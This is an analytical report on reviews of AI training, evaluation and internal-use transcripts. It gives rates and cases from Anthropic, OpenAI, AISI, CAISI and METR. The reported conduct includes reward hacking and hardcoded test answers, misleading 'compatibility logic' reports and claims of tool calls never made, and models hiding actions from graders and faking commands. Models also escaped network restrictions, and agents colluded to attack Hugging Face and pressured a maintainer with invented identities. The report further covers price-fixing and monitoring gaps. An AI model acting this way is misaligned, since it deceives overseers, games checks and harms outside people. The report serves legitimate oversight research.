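| Type of reasoning | Share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
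| Deception, all kinds | 0.37% | about 36 |
| – knowingly giving invented information | 0.31% | about 30 |
| – deliberately leaving out information | 0.08% | about 8 |
| – sycophancy | 0.01% | about 1 |
| Harmful actions, all kinds | 0.04% | about 4 |
| Distress | 0% | 0 |

The manual follow-up found that about 40% of the deceptive cases, and every case in which the model justified a harmful output, came from role-play that called for some dishonesty. Excluding the role-play leaves roughly 22 conversations, or about 0.2%. In most of those, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

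Two transcripts that Anthropic printed show how different such cases can be. One user asked for a scientific paper on sugar with references. The model planned to invent credible-looking references, and its paper listed more than 20 works, many of which do not exist. Another user asked for the episodes in one season of a television series. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not have the titles and ought to say so, then listed all eight correctly. In both transcripts the answer is more confident than the reasoning, so a classifier that compares them will flag both, but a person can see that only the first user received false information.

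The classifiers also checked for reward hacking and found none in these conversations. By the rule of three, the rate on prompts of this kind is probably below about 0.03%, provided the classifiers would have recognised it. Anthropic had first discovered some of the model's cheating by monitoring reasoning text in the same way on other material, so this result does not show that the model rarely cheated in general.

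### Hacking rates in two training environments

In May 2025, Anthropic published reward hacking rates from two training environments in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Classifiers tracked the reward hacking, and Anthropic included an older model for comparison.

| Model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 2% |
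| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no reward hacking in nearly ten thousand mixed conversations and a rate of 54% in one coding environment. Both figures are accurate, and they differ because the model had little opportunity to cheat in the conversations but plenty in the coding environment. The rate for the whole training run lies somewhere in between, and two environments are not enough to estimate it.

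The figures also provide a rough value for r, the correlation between episodes from one environment, which determines how many independent episodes a sample is worth. If both environments supplied the same number of episodes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall rate would be 29%, and each environment would be 25 percentage points away from it. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, r is the variance between environments divided by the total variance:

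r = 0.25² / (0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 0.30

The same calculation for Opus 4 gives an r of about 0.05. Twenty episodes from one environment would then give about as much information as three independent ones for the older model and ten for Opus 4. An estimate from two environments is unreliable, but it suggests that reviewers can't safely reuse one model's r for another.

Between the two generations, Anthropic closed loopholes in the environments, made the instructions match what the grader rewarded, and made the reward harder to exploit. It also improved its monitoring with new classifiers and open-ended exploration, and set up a team of human reviewers specially trained to spot reward hacks in coding environments. Hacking fell sharply afterwards, but because Anthropic made the changes together, the figures do not show which of them helped.

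A separate review used Clio and Docent to examine Opus 4's training behaviour. It found further cases of reward hacking, as well as accidentally impossible tasks such as the false Lean theorem. Anthropic did not publish the sample size or how often either problem occurred.

### What a hack looks like in the transcript

A single hacking rate includes acts that a reader would judge quite differently. While training the Claude 4 models, Anthropic investigated the kinds of hacks they used and published several examples from Opus 4.

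In one episode, the model had to add size tracking to a query-parsing library and could not work out why a test expected 10. After several failures, it wrote a branch that returned 10 for that test's input and described this as clearly a hack. It made a couple more attempts to find a better solution, then submitted the code with the branch still in it.

In another task, the model had to lay out text for a console display. It found that the tests contradicted the written requirements, and it built a wrapper that returned ready-made output to pass the tests. In its final message, the model reported that all tests passed and mentioned the contradiction, but it described the wrapper only as "compatibility logic".

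Both cases are special-casing, and a classifier would count each once. In the first, the user could learn about the hack from the model's own commentary, but in the second they would have to read the code to find out what "compatibility logic" meant. For a reviewer interested in character, this difference in candour probably matters more than the hack. Anthropic also describes code written to detect whether a test is running it. This is worse than either case because such code can behave well in tests and badly everywhere else.

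### A model reads the whole training run

By February 2026, Anthropic was reviewing training on a much larger scale, sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised them recursively, then rated each summary for how surprising or concerning the model's behaviour was. Anthropic called the review automated and did not mention anyone reading the transcripts.

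The most common problems were misrepresented tool results, overeager actions and "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between answers in its reasoning. Anthropic did not report how often these problems occurred.

Asking broadly about anything surprising produced a more varied list than a classifier for special-casing could have. Opus 4.6 made up data such as stock prices. It claimed success on programming tasks because some tests had passed, and claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. When a tool result contained a malicious instruction aimed at the model, it sometimes didn't tell the user. Early snapshots wrote unacceptable sexual content, and some reasoning text sounded distressed or conflicted.

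Anthropic concluded that none of this clearly undermined its overall assessment of the model. It saw no clear case of a deceptive or very surprising action that was not "roughly oriented toward solving the task at hand", and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. It also noted that training was still changing these behaviours, so they are not direct evidence of how the finished model behaves.

That conclusion is about sabotage and hidden aims, and it does not cover a good deal of ordinary dishonesty. For example, a model that claims to have run a tool it never called is being dishonest in order to finish its task, so the behaviour falls within the exception. The conclusion is also based on Sonnet 4.5's ratings of summaries it had written itself, so a detail it left out of a summary could not affect the rating.

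### Getting round restrictions

The April 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview had the same design, with two improvements. Anthropic used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to summarise and rate several hundred thousand transcripts, and several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Anthropic did not publish how many transcripts the researchers read for this review.

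The most notable finding was that the model occasionally bypassed the network restrictions in its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. More broadly, when something blocked the model, it sometimes gave itself more access than the task allowed, for example by getting a command line from an interface meant only for pointing and clicking, or by recovering information the task had hidden. The summarising tool flagged this broader behaviour in about 0.2% of episodes. Prompts telling the model to avoid such behaviour did not always prevent it.

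If the sample contained 300,000 transcripts, these rates would mean about 150 attempts to get round network restrictions, 30 successes and 600 flags for gaining extra access. Several researchers could read all the attempts and successes in a few days, as there would be about 180 transcripts, or 150 if the attempts include the successes.

The 0.2% is the least certain of the three figures, because it counts flags from a screening model. If the model wrongly flagged one clean transcript in a thousand, half of those 600 flags would be false alarms. The model must also have missed some cases, which would raise the true rate. Anthropic did not publish the model's precision or recall.

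An average over all episodes can also hide high rates in a few environments. For example, the overall rate would be 0.05% if the model tried to reach the internet in 5% of episodes in 1% of environments and never in the rest. Anthropic partly addresses this by noting that the behaviour was rare even where it could have worked and helped. But it didn't give separate rates for those environments, and rates can differ widely between environments, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54% and 4% did.

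In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete its task, which is somewhat reassuring. This suggests that the motive was the same as in special-casing, to get the task done by any available route. The consequences could still be much worse, because a special case spoils one program, whereas an agent that breaks out of its environment can affect systems unrelated to the task.

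Mythos Preview also showed the overeager behaviour of earlier models. It made sweeping changes when the user wanted a local fix, deleted failing tests, and entered placeholder data into what looked like production systems. Anthropic saw stranger behaviour in at least a few episodes. The model retried one failed action hundreds of times, cited sources it had not consulted, and used very narrow readings of explicit rules to justify getting around them. In one favourable case, the model began a task involving harmful content, recognised this partway through, and undid its own work.

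A review of training behaviour also played a small part in an earlier decision to let staff use an early snapshot as an agent. Anthropic first held the snapshot back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks, including a look at recent behaviour in training. The checks showed that the snapshot sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult mathematical problems, much as Opus 4 had done with the false theorem a year before. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic allowed the model into internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only during that use, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24-hour window had encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures.

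### Reasoning about the grader

In a small number of episodes from Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found evidence that it was reasoning about how a grader would score its work. In one episode, it was working out how to obscure certain actions so that the grader would not notice them. None of this appeared in the model's reasoning text.

A person reading that episode would have seen the actions and an innocent explanation, or no explanation. One weakness of the evidence is that researchers have to interpret patterns of activity inside a network, and their interpretation is harder for an outsider to check than a quotation. Anthropic published no rate for these cases.

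The next review with a published rate covered Claude Opus 4.8, which did some of this reasoning openly. Anthropic again sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and rated the summaries, and several researchers again read summaries and related transcripts. The most notable finding was that the model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from the task's stated purpose.

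The 0.1% combines four kinds of behaviour:

- The model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch.
- It worked out the scoring formula by comparing candidate answers with a known baseline score, then optimised for the formula.
- It presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or had never derived, because of what it assumed about the grader.
- It wondered whether the task "might be a trap" to catch a particular behaviour.

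These differ in seriousness. The second might be legitimate in a contest where the score is the stated goal, though Anthropic counted only cases that went against the intent of the task. The third is dishonest towards whoever receives the answer. The fourth is only a thought, and a model that suspects a trap may behave well as a result. Without separate figures, a reader cannot tell whether the 0.1% consists mostly of false answers or of suspicion.

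The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence for the rate itself. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with what it had found "anecdotally" in earlier models, so there is no earlier percentage for comparison. Anthropic had also changed the screening model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which may be better at detecting remarks about graders. Running the newer screening model on saved transcripts from an older training run would help show whether the rate increased.

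Anthropic studied grader awareness further in Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, measuring it during training as part of an analysis of the model's internals. Anthropic reports that this awareness became more common as training progressed, varied between groups of coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. When researchers suppressed it, the model communicated differently in coding environments, which means that thinking about the grader was influencing what the model wrote. Anthropic notes that the model did not always put such thoughts into words.

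Thinking about the grader may well earn more reward, because a model that correctly guesses what a grader checks will often score higher than one that works only from the instructions. That would explain why such thinking increases during training. Other causes are possible, such as a growing share of coding tasks later in training, but the reward explanation also fits the variation between environments, since some graders are much easier to guess than others.

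### Glitches and invented information

Claude Sonnet 5, also from June 2026, is a smaller model than Mythos 5 and had a smaller review. Anthropic sampled several tens of thousands of training transcripts, had other Claude models summarise them, and did some ad hoc exploration. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand over the whole alignment assessment, which covered much more than training.

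The most notable finding was a very large increase in what Anthropic calls "glitchy" sequences in the reasoning text. In one example, the model was reasoning in English, inserted a single Chinese character mid-phrase for no apparent reason, and then continued normally. Characters from non-Latin scripts became more frequent during training. They then became rarer in the text that users see, but not in the reasoning text.

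Glitches in a model's reasoning are not character flaws, but they affect how well people can look for such flaws. The usual explanation for glitches that appear in the reasoning but not in the visible answers would be that training penalised them only in the answers. Anthropic has said that it generally does not reward its recent models' reasoning for looking a particular way. This policy is useful because a model rewarded for tidy reasoning may learn to hide things in it, but people may find the resulting text harder to follow.

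The review also found that Sonnet 5 more often invented information, especially when a task lacked the information needed to solve it. Earlier reviews had found the same behavior, and it resembles what Opus 4 did with the false theorem. Anthropic saw little sign of highly surprising actions and no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

The smaller sample weakens that reassurance for the rarest behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a random sample of 50,000 has a 39% chance of containing at least one case, compared with 95% for a sample of 300,000. For behaviours as common as Mythos Preview's network attempts, the difference hardly matters, because 50,000 transcripts would still contain about 25 of them.

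### Comparing the reviews

The three largest reviews used similar methods, so their lists of behaviours can usefully be compared. A dash means that Anthropic did not list the behaviour among that review's findings, though the model may still have shown it.

| Behaviour in training | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing missing inputs or data | Listed | Listed | Listed |
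| Switching between answers or interpretations | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Misrepresenting tool results | Listed | Listed | – |
| Overeager changes | Listed | Listed | – |
| Silently reinterpreting apparent typos | – | Listed | Listed |
| Repeating a failed action many times | – | Listed | Listed |
| Unexpected language switching | – | Listed | Listed |
| Arguing around an explicit rule | – | Listed | Listed |
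| Recovering hidden or leaked answers | – | Listed | Listed |
| Getting round network restrictions | – | Listed | – |

All three reviews, and Sonnet 5's, found models inventing inputs. This is the best candidate for a disposition that has persisted across models, partly because the tasks that provoke it, those with something missing, are so common in training. The network attempts are weaker evidence of a trend, because Opus 4.6 may never have made one, or Sonnet 4.5 may have reduced it to a line about downloading data.

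The published rates cannot be used to rank the models, because they measure different behaviours in different environments, and different models read the transcripts. Mythos Preview's 0.2% is a rate of flags for gaining extra access, Opus 4.8's 0.1% is the share of episodes with speculation about a grader, and Opus 4's 15% comes from a single environment. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Claude 4 models can be compared fairly, because Anthropic reported the same kind of classifier rate for all three in the same two environments. No other comparison here supports a firm statement about progress.

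All of these figures describe one company's models, so they can't show whether models from OpenAI or Google DeepMind behave better or worse in training. To make that comparison possible, each developer would have to publish the sample, the share of it that people read, a definition of the behaviour and a rate, ideally broken down by environment. Anthropic has not yet published all four for any one finding. Until developers agree on a format, the company that reports most will tend to look worst, but a published rate of 0.05% is no reason to think less of a developer when its competitors' rates are unknown.

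The underlying problem is probably widespread. Barber and Denain's interviewees were very concerned about reward hacking, which suggests that models do exploit badly built tasks.

The table lists the main findings, including the one check that did not use training episodes.

| Model | Sample | Reader | Finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Training transcripts, number not stated | Automatic classifiers | Special-casing and edited tests | Not stated |
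| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9,833 conversations from outside training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; people followed up flagged cases | Deceptive reasoning | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two training environments | Automatic classifiers | Reward hacking | 54% and 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two training environments | Automatic classifiers | Reward hacking | 15% and 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two training environments | Automatic classifiers | Reward hacking | 13% and 2% |
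| Claude Opus 4 | Training transcripts, number not stated | Clio and Docent; human share not stated | Reward hacking and undisclosed impossible tasks | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several hundred thousand training transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misrepresented tool results, overeager actions, answer thrashing | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Several hundred thousand training transcripts | Claude Opus 4.6; several researchers read summaries and related transcripts | Attempts to get round network restrictions | About 0.05% |
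| | | | Successful attempts | About 0.01% |
| | | | Gaining extra access when blocked | About 0.2% (flagged) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several hundred thousand training transcripts | Claude Opus 4.7; several researchers read summaries and related transcripts | Speculation about satisfying a grader against the intent of the task | Roughly 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Several tens of thousands of training transcripts | Other Claude models, with some ad hoc exploration | Glitches in reasoning text; invented information | Clear increases in both |

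## What reviews of evaluation and internal-use logs have found

Government institutes, universities and non-profits run their own evaluations, so reviews of evaluation logs cover models from several companies. These reviews have revealed model dispositions, capability limits and broken tests, often in the same transcripts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during evaluations, and the reviews that followed were among the largest so far.

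### Refusals that looked like a lack of skill

For the hacking study mentioned earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had nine anonymised models from two developers attempt 71 tasks ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The researchers wanted to know whether such pass rates accurately reflected what the models could do.

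They began by reading failed runs on ten tasks by hand. Next they recorded the length of each transcript, the types of message in it and the tools the model used, none of which needed a language model. Finally, they searched for keywords and had GPT-4.1 check messages in a subset of transcripts for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible.

The most serious problem concerned a model labelled B4. About 30% of its transcripts were some 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those were refusals, which it usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. Its low score therefore partly reflected a disposition to refuse hacking tasks, and AISI could not say how many it would have solved if it had tried. The refusals looked more bizarre than they were because an attempt ended only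 when the model found the answer or ran out of tokens or context. A model that declined could not end the attempt, and the program kept responding that its submission was incorrect.

Other models gave up more gradually, and their behaviour is harder to classify. In 20% to 60% of their messages on ten unsolved tasks, three models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Some may have judged their own abilities correctly. But the agents had instructions to work without a user's help, and long messages of resignation tended to coincide with fewer tool calls, so AISI suspected that different prompts might have kept the models working. One model also showed a disposition that was not dangerous, using idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages and beginning its farewell with "My dearest friend".

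The evidence for B4's refusals is strong because the keyword search and the count of tool calls agree. The GPT-4.1 results are weaker because it labeled one message at a time, without the reasoning text, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels. Two of the reasoning models produced very little reasoning text, even though AISI had set their reasoning to "high", so a reviewer looking for motives would have had little to read.

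### Cheating in CAISI's old logs

In 2025, CAISI, the US centre that contributed to the guide on scanners, searched logs it had collected for other purposes. Three language models reviewed each transcript for cheating. They received the score, the benchmark's marking scheme and details of the intended solution, and rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

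| Benchmark | Successful cheating | Share of logs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing tests without a general fix | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Causing the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

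Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview of the results, call these rates lower bounds, since the model reviewers could have missed cases.

People also refined the automated screening. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with model reviewers deliberately set to flag too much, which might include any internet search. Staff read the flagged cases and tightened the marking scheme. CAISI looked for unclear rules where the three models disagreed. The models also tended to mistake legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI told them what the intended solution was.

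The highest rate in the table, 4.8% on CVE-Bench, reflects the test more than the models. CVE-Bench asks an agent to use a particular software flaw to produce an effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Several models produced the effect by cruder means, often on the same few tasks, and CAISI's instructions had not required them to use the flaw. CAISI still counted these runs as cheating because it wanted to know whether the score measured the intended skill. NIST, its parent agency, explains that the definition of cheating is not limited to breaking explicit rules. Someone reviewing the transcripts for character problems would have to treat most of these runs as ambiguous.

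The five o4-mini cases look more like a disposition. In one, the model had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check instead. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, and all five cases of this kind came from o4-mini. If the cases had been spread randomly among the models, the chance of all five coming from the same one would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. But five cases are only about 1% of o4-mini's attempts, and they all come from one benchmark.

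Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the secret answer on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Guessing is at most a mild offence, since a person in a hacking competition might try it too. Some models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which achieved nothing because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. Editing the tests reveals more about character than guessing does, because the model was trying to change how its work would be graded. However, CAISI reports a human check only for the successful cases, so the evidence on failed attempts depends more on the model reviewers.

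CAISI has since taken its coding evaluations offline and restricted internet access in its hacking evaluations. It also rewrote its rules, partly because some had been too strict. The old CVE-Bench instructions barred agents from looking up any more information about the flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the program's source code. The clearer rules reduced false alarms in transcript review.

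### Searches across more models and benchmarks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025), a project led by researchers at Princeton University, covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Language models helped search the logs, and people checked the flagged ones by hand. The project found agents that searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards while booking flights. Searching for the benchmark is a shortcut that the test left open. Misusing a card could be a capability failure or a disposition, depending on the transcript, because an agent may mix up two card numbers or knowingly ignore what the customer said.

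AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking evaluations in 2026, using a stricter definition than CAISI's. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut. A language model monitor labelled whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found.

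Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate can't be compared with CAISI's, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI's table shows successes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability. This makes a disposition to cheat a more plausible explanation than it was for CVE-Bench, since AISI's tasks had a defined scope and rules.

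When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning text either. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is much stronger evidence about character than the action alone.

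AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the published figures, but this assurance depends on the reviewers catching any cheating that occurred.

### Misconduct in a test of business skill

Some evidence about character comes from tests designed to measure something else. In Vending-Bench, a test by the firm Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and is scored on how much money it ends up with. When Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model colluded with competitors on prices and told a customer that a refund was coming but did not send it. Both actions save or earn money, so they could only raise the model's score.

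The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which partly explains its conduct. It had not been told to mislead customers, though, and many human shopkeepers with the same instructions would have sent the refund. Anthropic later reported that another model, Claude Fable 5, rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical. Similar conduct in two models suggests a disposition that appears when a task is scored on a single number, although both cases come from simulations.

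For its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also manually read high-scoring transcripts from its automated audit. This can show why a judge gave a high score and whether the score was fair, but the transcripts are selected using traits the judge was already asked to rate. Vending-Bench did not score honesty, so someone had to look at how the model was making money to judge whether it was being honest.

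### What staff noticed and what monitoring found

Developers can also learn from their own employees' use of a model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic held a company-wide testing exercise that collected over 100 reports from staff and revealed no major new alignment concern.

A year later, Anthropic was using offline monitoring on its internal coding agents, meaning that a monitor examined transcripts after the work was done. Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview produced much more worrying behaviour than the earlier exercise had. The model tried to get around restrictions when something blocked it, and it took reckless actions such as searching for users' credentials through low-level access to running processes.

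This comparison does not prove that monitoring works better than asking staff, because Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4 and Anthropic was using agents for more work by then. But there are good reasons to expect monitoring to find more. An employee who gives an agent a long task often sees only the result, while a monitor can examine every command. Monitoring can also cover far more sessions, which makes it more likely to catch rare behaviour.

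Staff reports can show what the person who set the task wanted, which may not be clear from the transcript. They work well alongside transcript review if employees can easily attach a transcript to a complaint.

Anthropic's monitoring also had a large gap. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran only an automated review of a sample of the transcripts afterward.

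### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

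Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. That transcript already existed when Anthropic published its assessment of the finished model in February.

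Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. That was far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

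Finding all four again is a useful check, but four cases is a small sample. By the exact formula used earlier for empty samples, a search with only 47% recall would still have about a 5% chance of catching all of them. Recall may also be lower for unknown incidents than for these four, because a model-based search had already found three of them. Because the first stage looked for internet access, the result provides little evidence about misconduct inside a sealed environment.

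The incidents involved a broken test, but they also revealed the models' dispositions. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

The longest part of Anthropic's later analysis concerns Claude Mythos 5, which had published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual tool results from that run, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way. Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the evidence but explained it away while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.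 It considers the model's willingness to risk harm for its task a separate fault, which it calls recklessness.

The other models behaved differently after the same kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. An internal research model first decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it was on the real internet and stopped. When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on with the attack. Its stopping may therefore have been luck, and a reviewer who saw only the original transcript would have given it too much credit.

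### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted harmful code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, starting on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

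Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. The difference between the models is suggestive, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned action elsewhere.

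AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the information it needed, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior. AISI has not determined when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

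### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

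*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report by three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, whom OpenAI let work at its offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

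OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents carried out the attack, but not how many of the agents that knew about it stayed out. After the researchers pointed out the sample's limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. From these, the researchers estimated that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had joined the attack. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, which suggested that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

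The researchers read only selected passages, a small part of this material. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced more than a thousand pages, which the researchers found hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's harmful act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct.

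Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people alone could not have investigated the incident in the time available. Their broad account is still credible because several findings can be checked against the messages and the transcripts. The agents' motives and the selected anecdotes are less certain.

The developers of the ExploitGym benchmark estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these targets. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark scored answers. But the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended method, and the agents recognised that attacking another company was out of scope and unethical. They joined the attack because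 they thought it would help their shared effort to cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

This points to a disposition, but it depends heavily on the setting. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Ordinary users would therefore rarely see the behaviour that the test set-up brought out, which is a reason to review evaluation and internal-use logs separately from customer conversations.

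The investigation also found that reviewers cannot always rely on tool results to establish the facts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked commands, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and they wanted to make a forbidden way of getting the answer look legitimate. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests that the agents discussed openly in their reasoning text, but they could not rule out more careful fakes.

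### How long the evidence waited

The delay between an act and its discovery varied from days to months.

| Case | When it happened | When the organisation recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking evaluation | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | An alert about network traffic |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | A conversation with Hugging Face about stolen credentials |
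| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Collecting transcripts for METR |

OpenAI's delay was longer than nine days, because staff had seen earlier warning signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

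Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible, although the transcripts that would have shown this had been on its systems throughout.

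Routine transcript reading gave the first warning in none of the three cases in the table. In a study of benchmark cheating, a delay of several months may do little harm beyond leaving some scores too high. When agents have access to real systems, reading transcripts afterwards can explain an attack but can't prevent it. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and Anthropic has deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. OpenAI plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves the problem. The automatic pause may be the most useful of these changes for a case like the alert of 27 June, when people investigated the warning but let the evaluation continue.

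## How a review can miss a problem

A review can miss a problem even when people read the transcripts in good time. Sometimes the sample is too small or the readers are tired, but a large and careful review can also fail. The model may never encounter the situation that brings out the behaviour, or the behaviour may take a form that isn't obvious in the transcript and that the reader doesn't notice.

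### Testing in the wrong situations

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company added the 24-hour review mentioned earlier.

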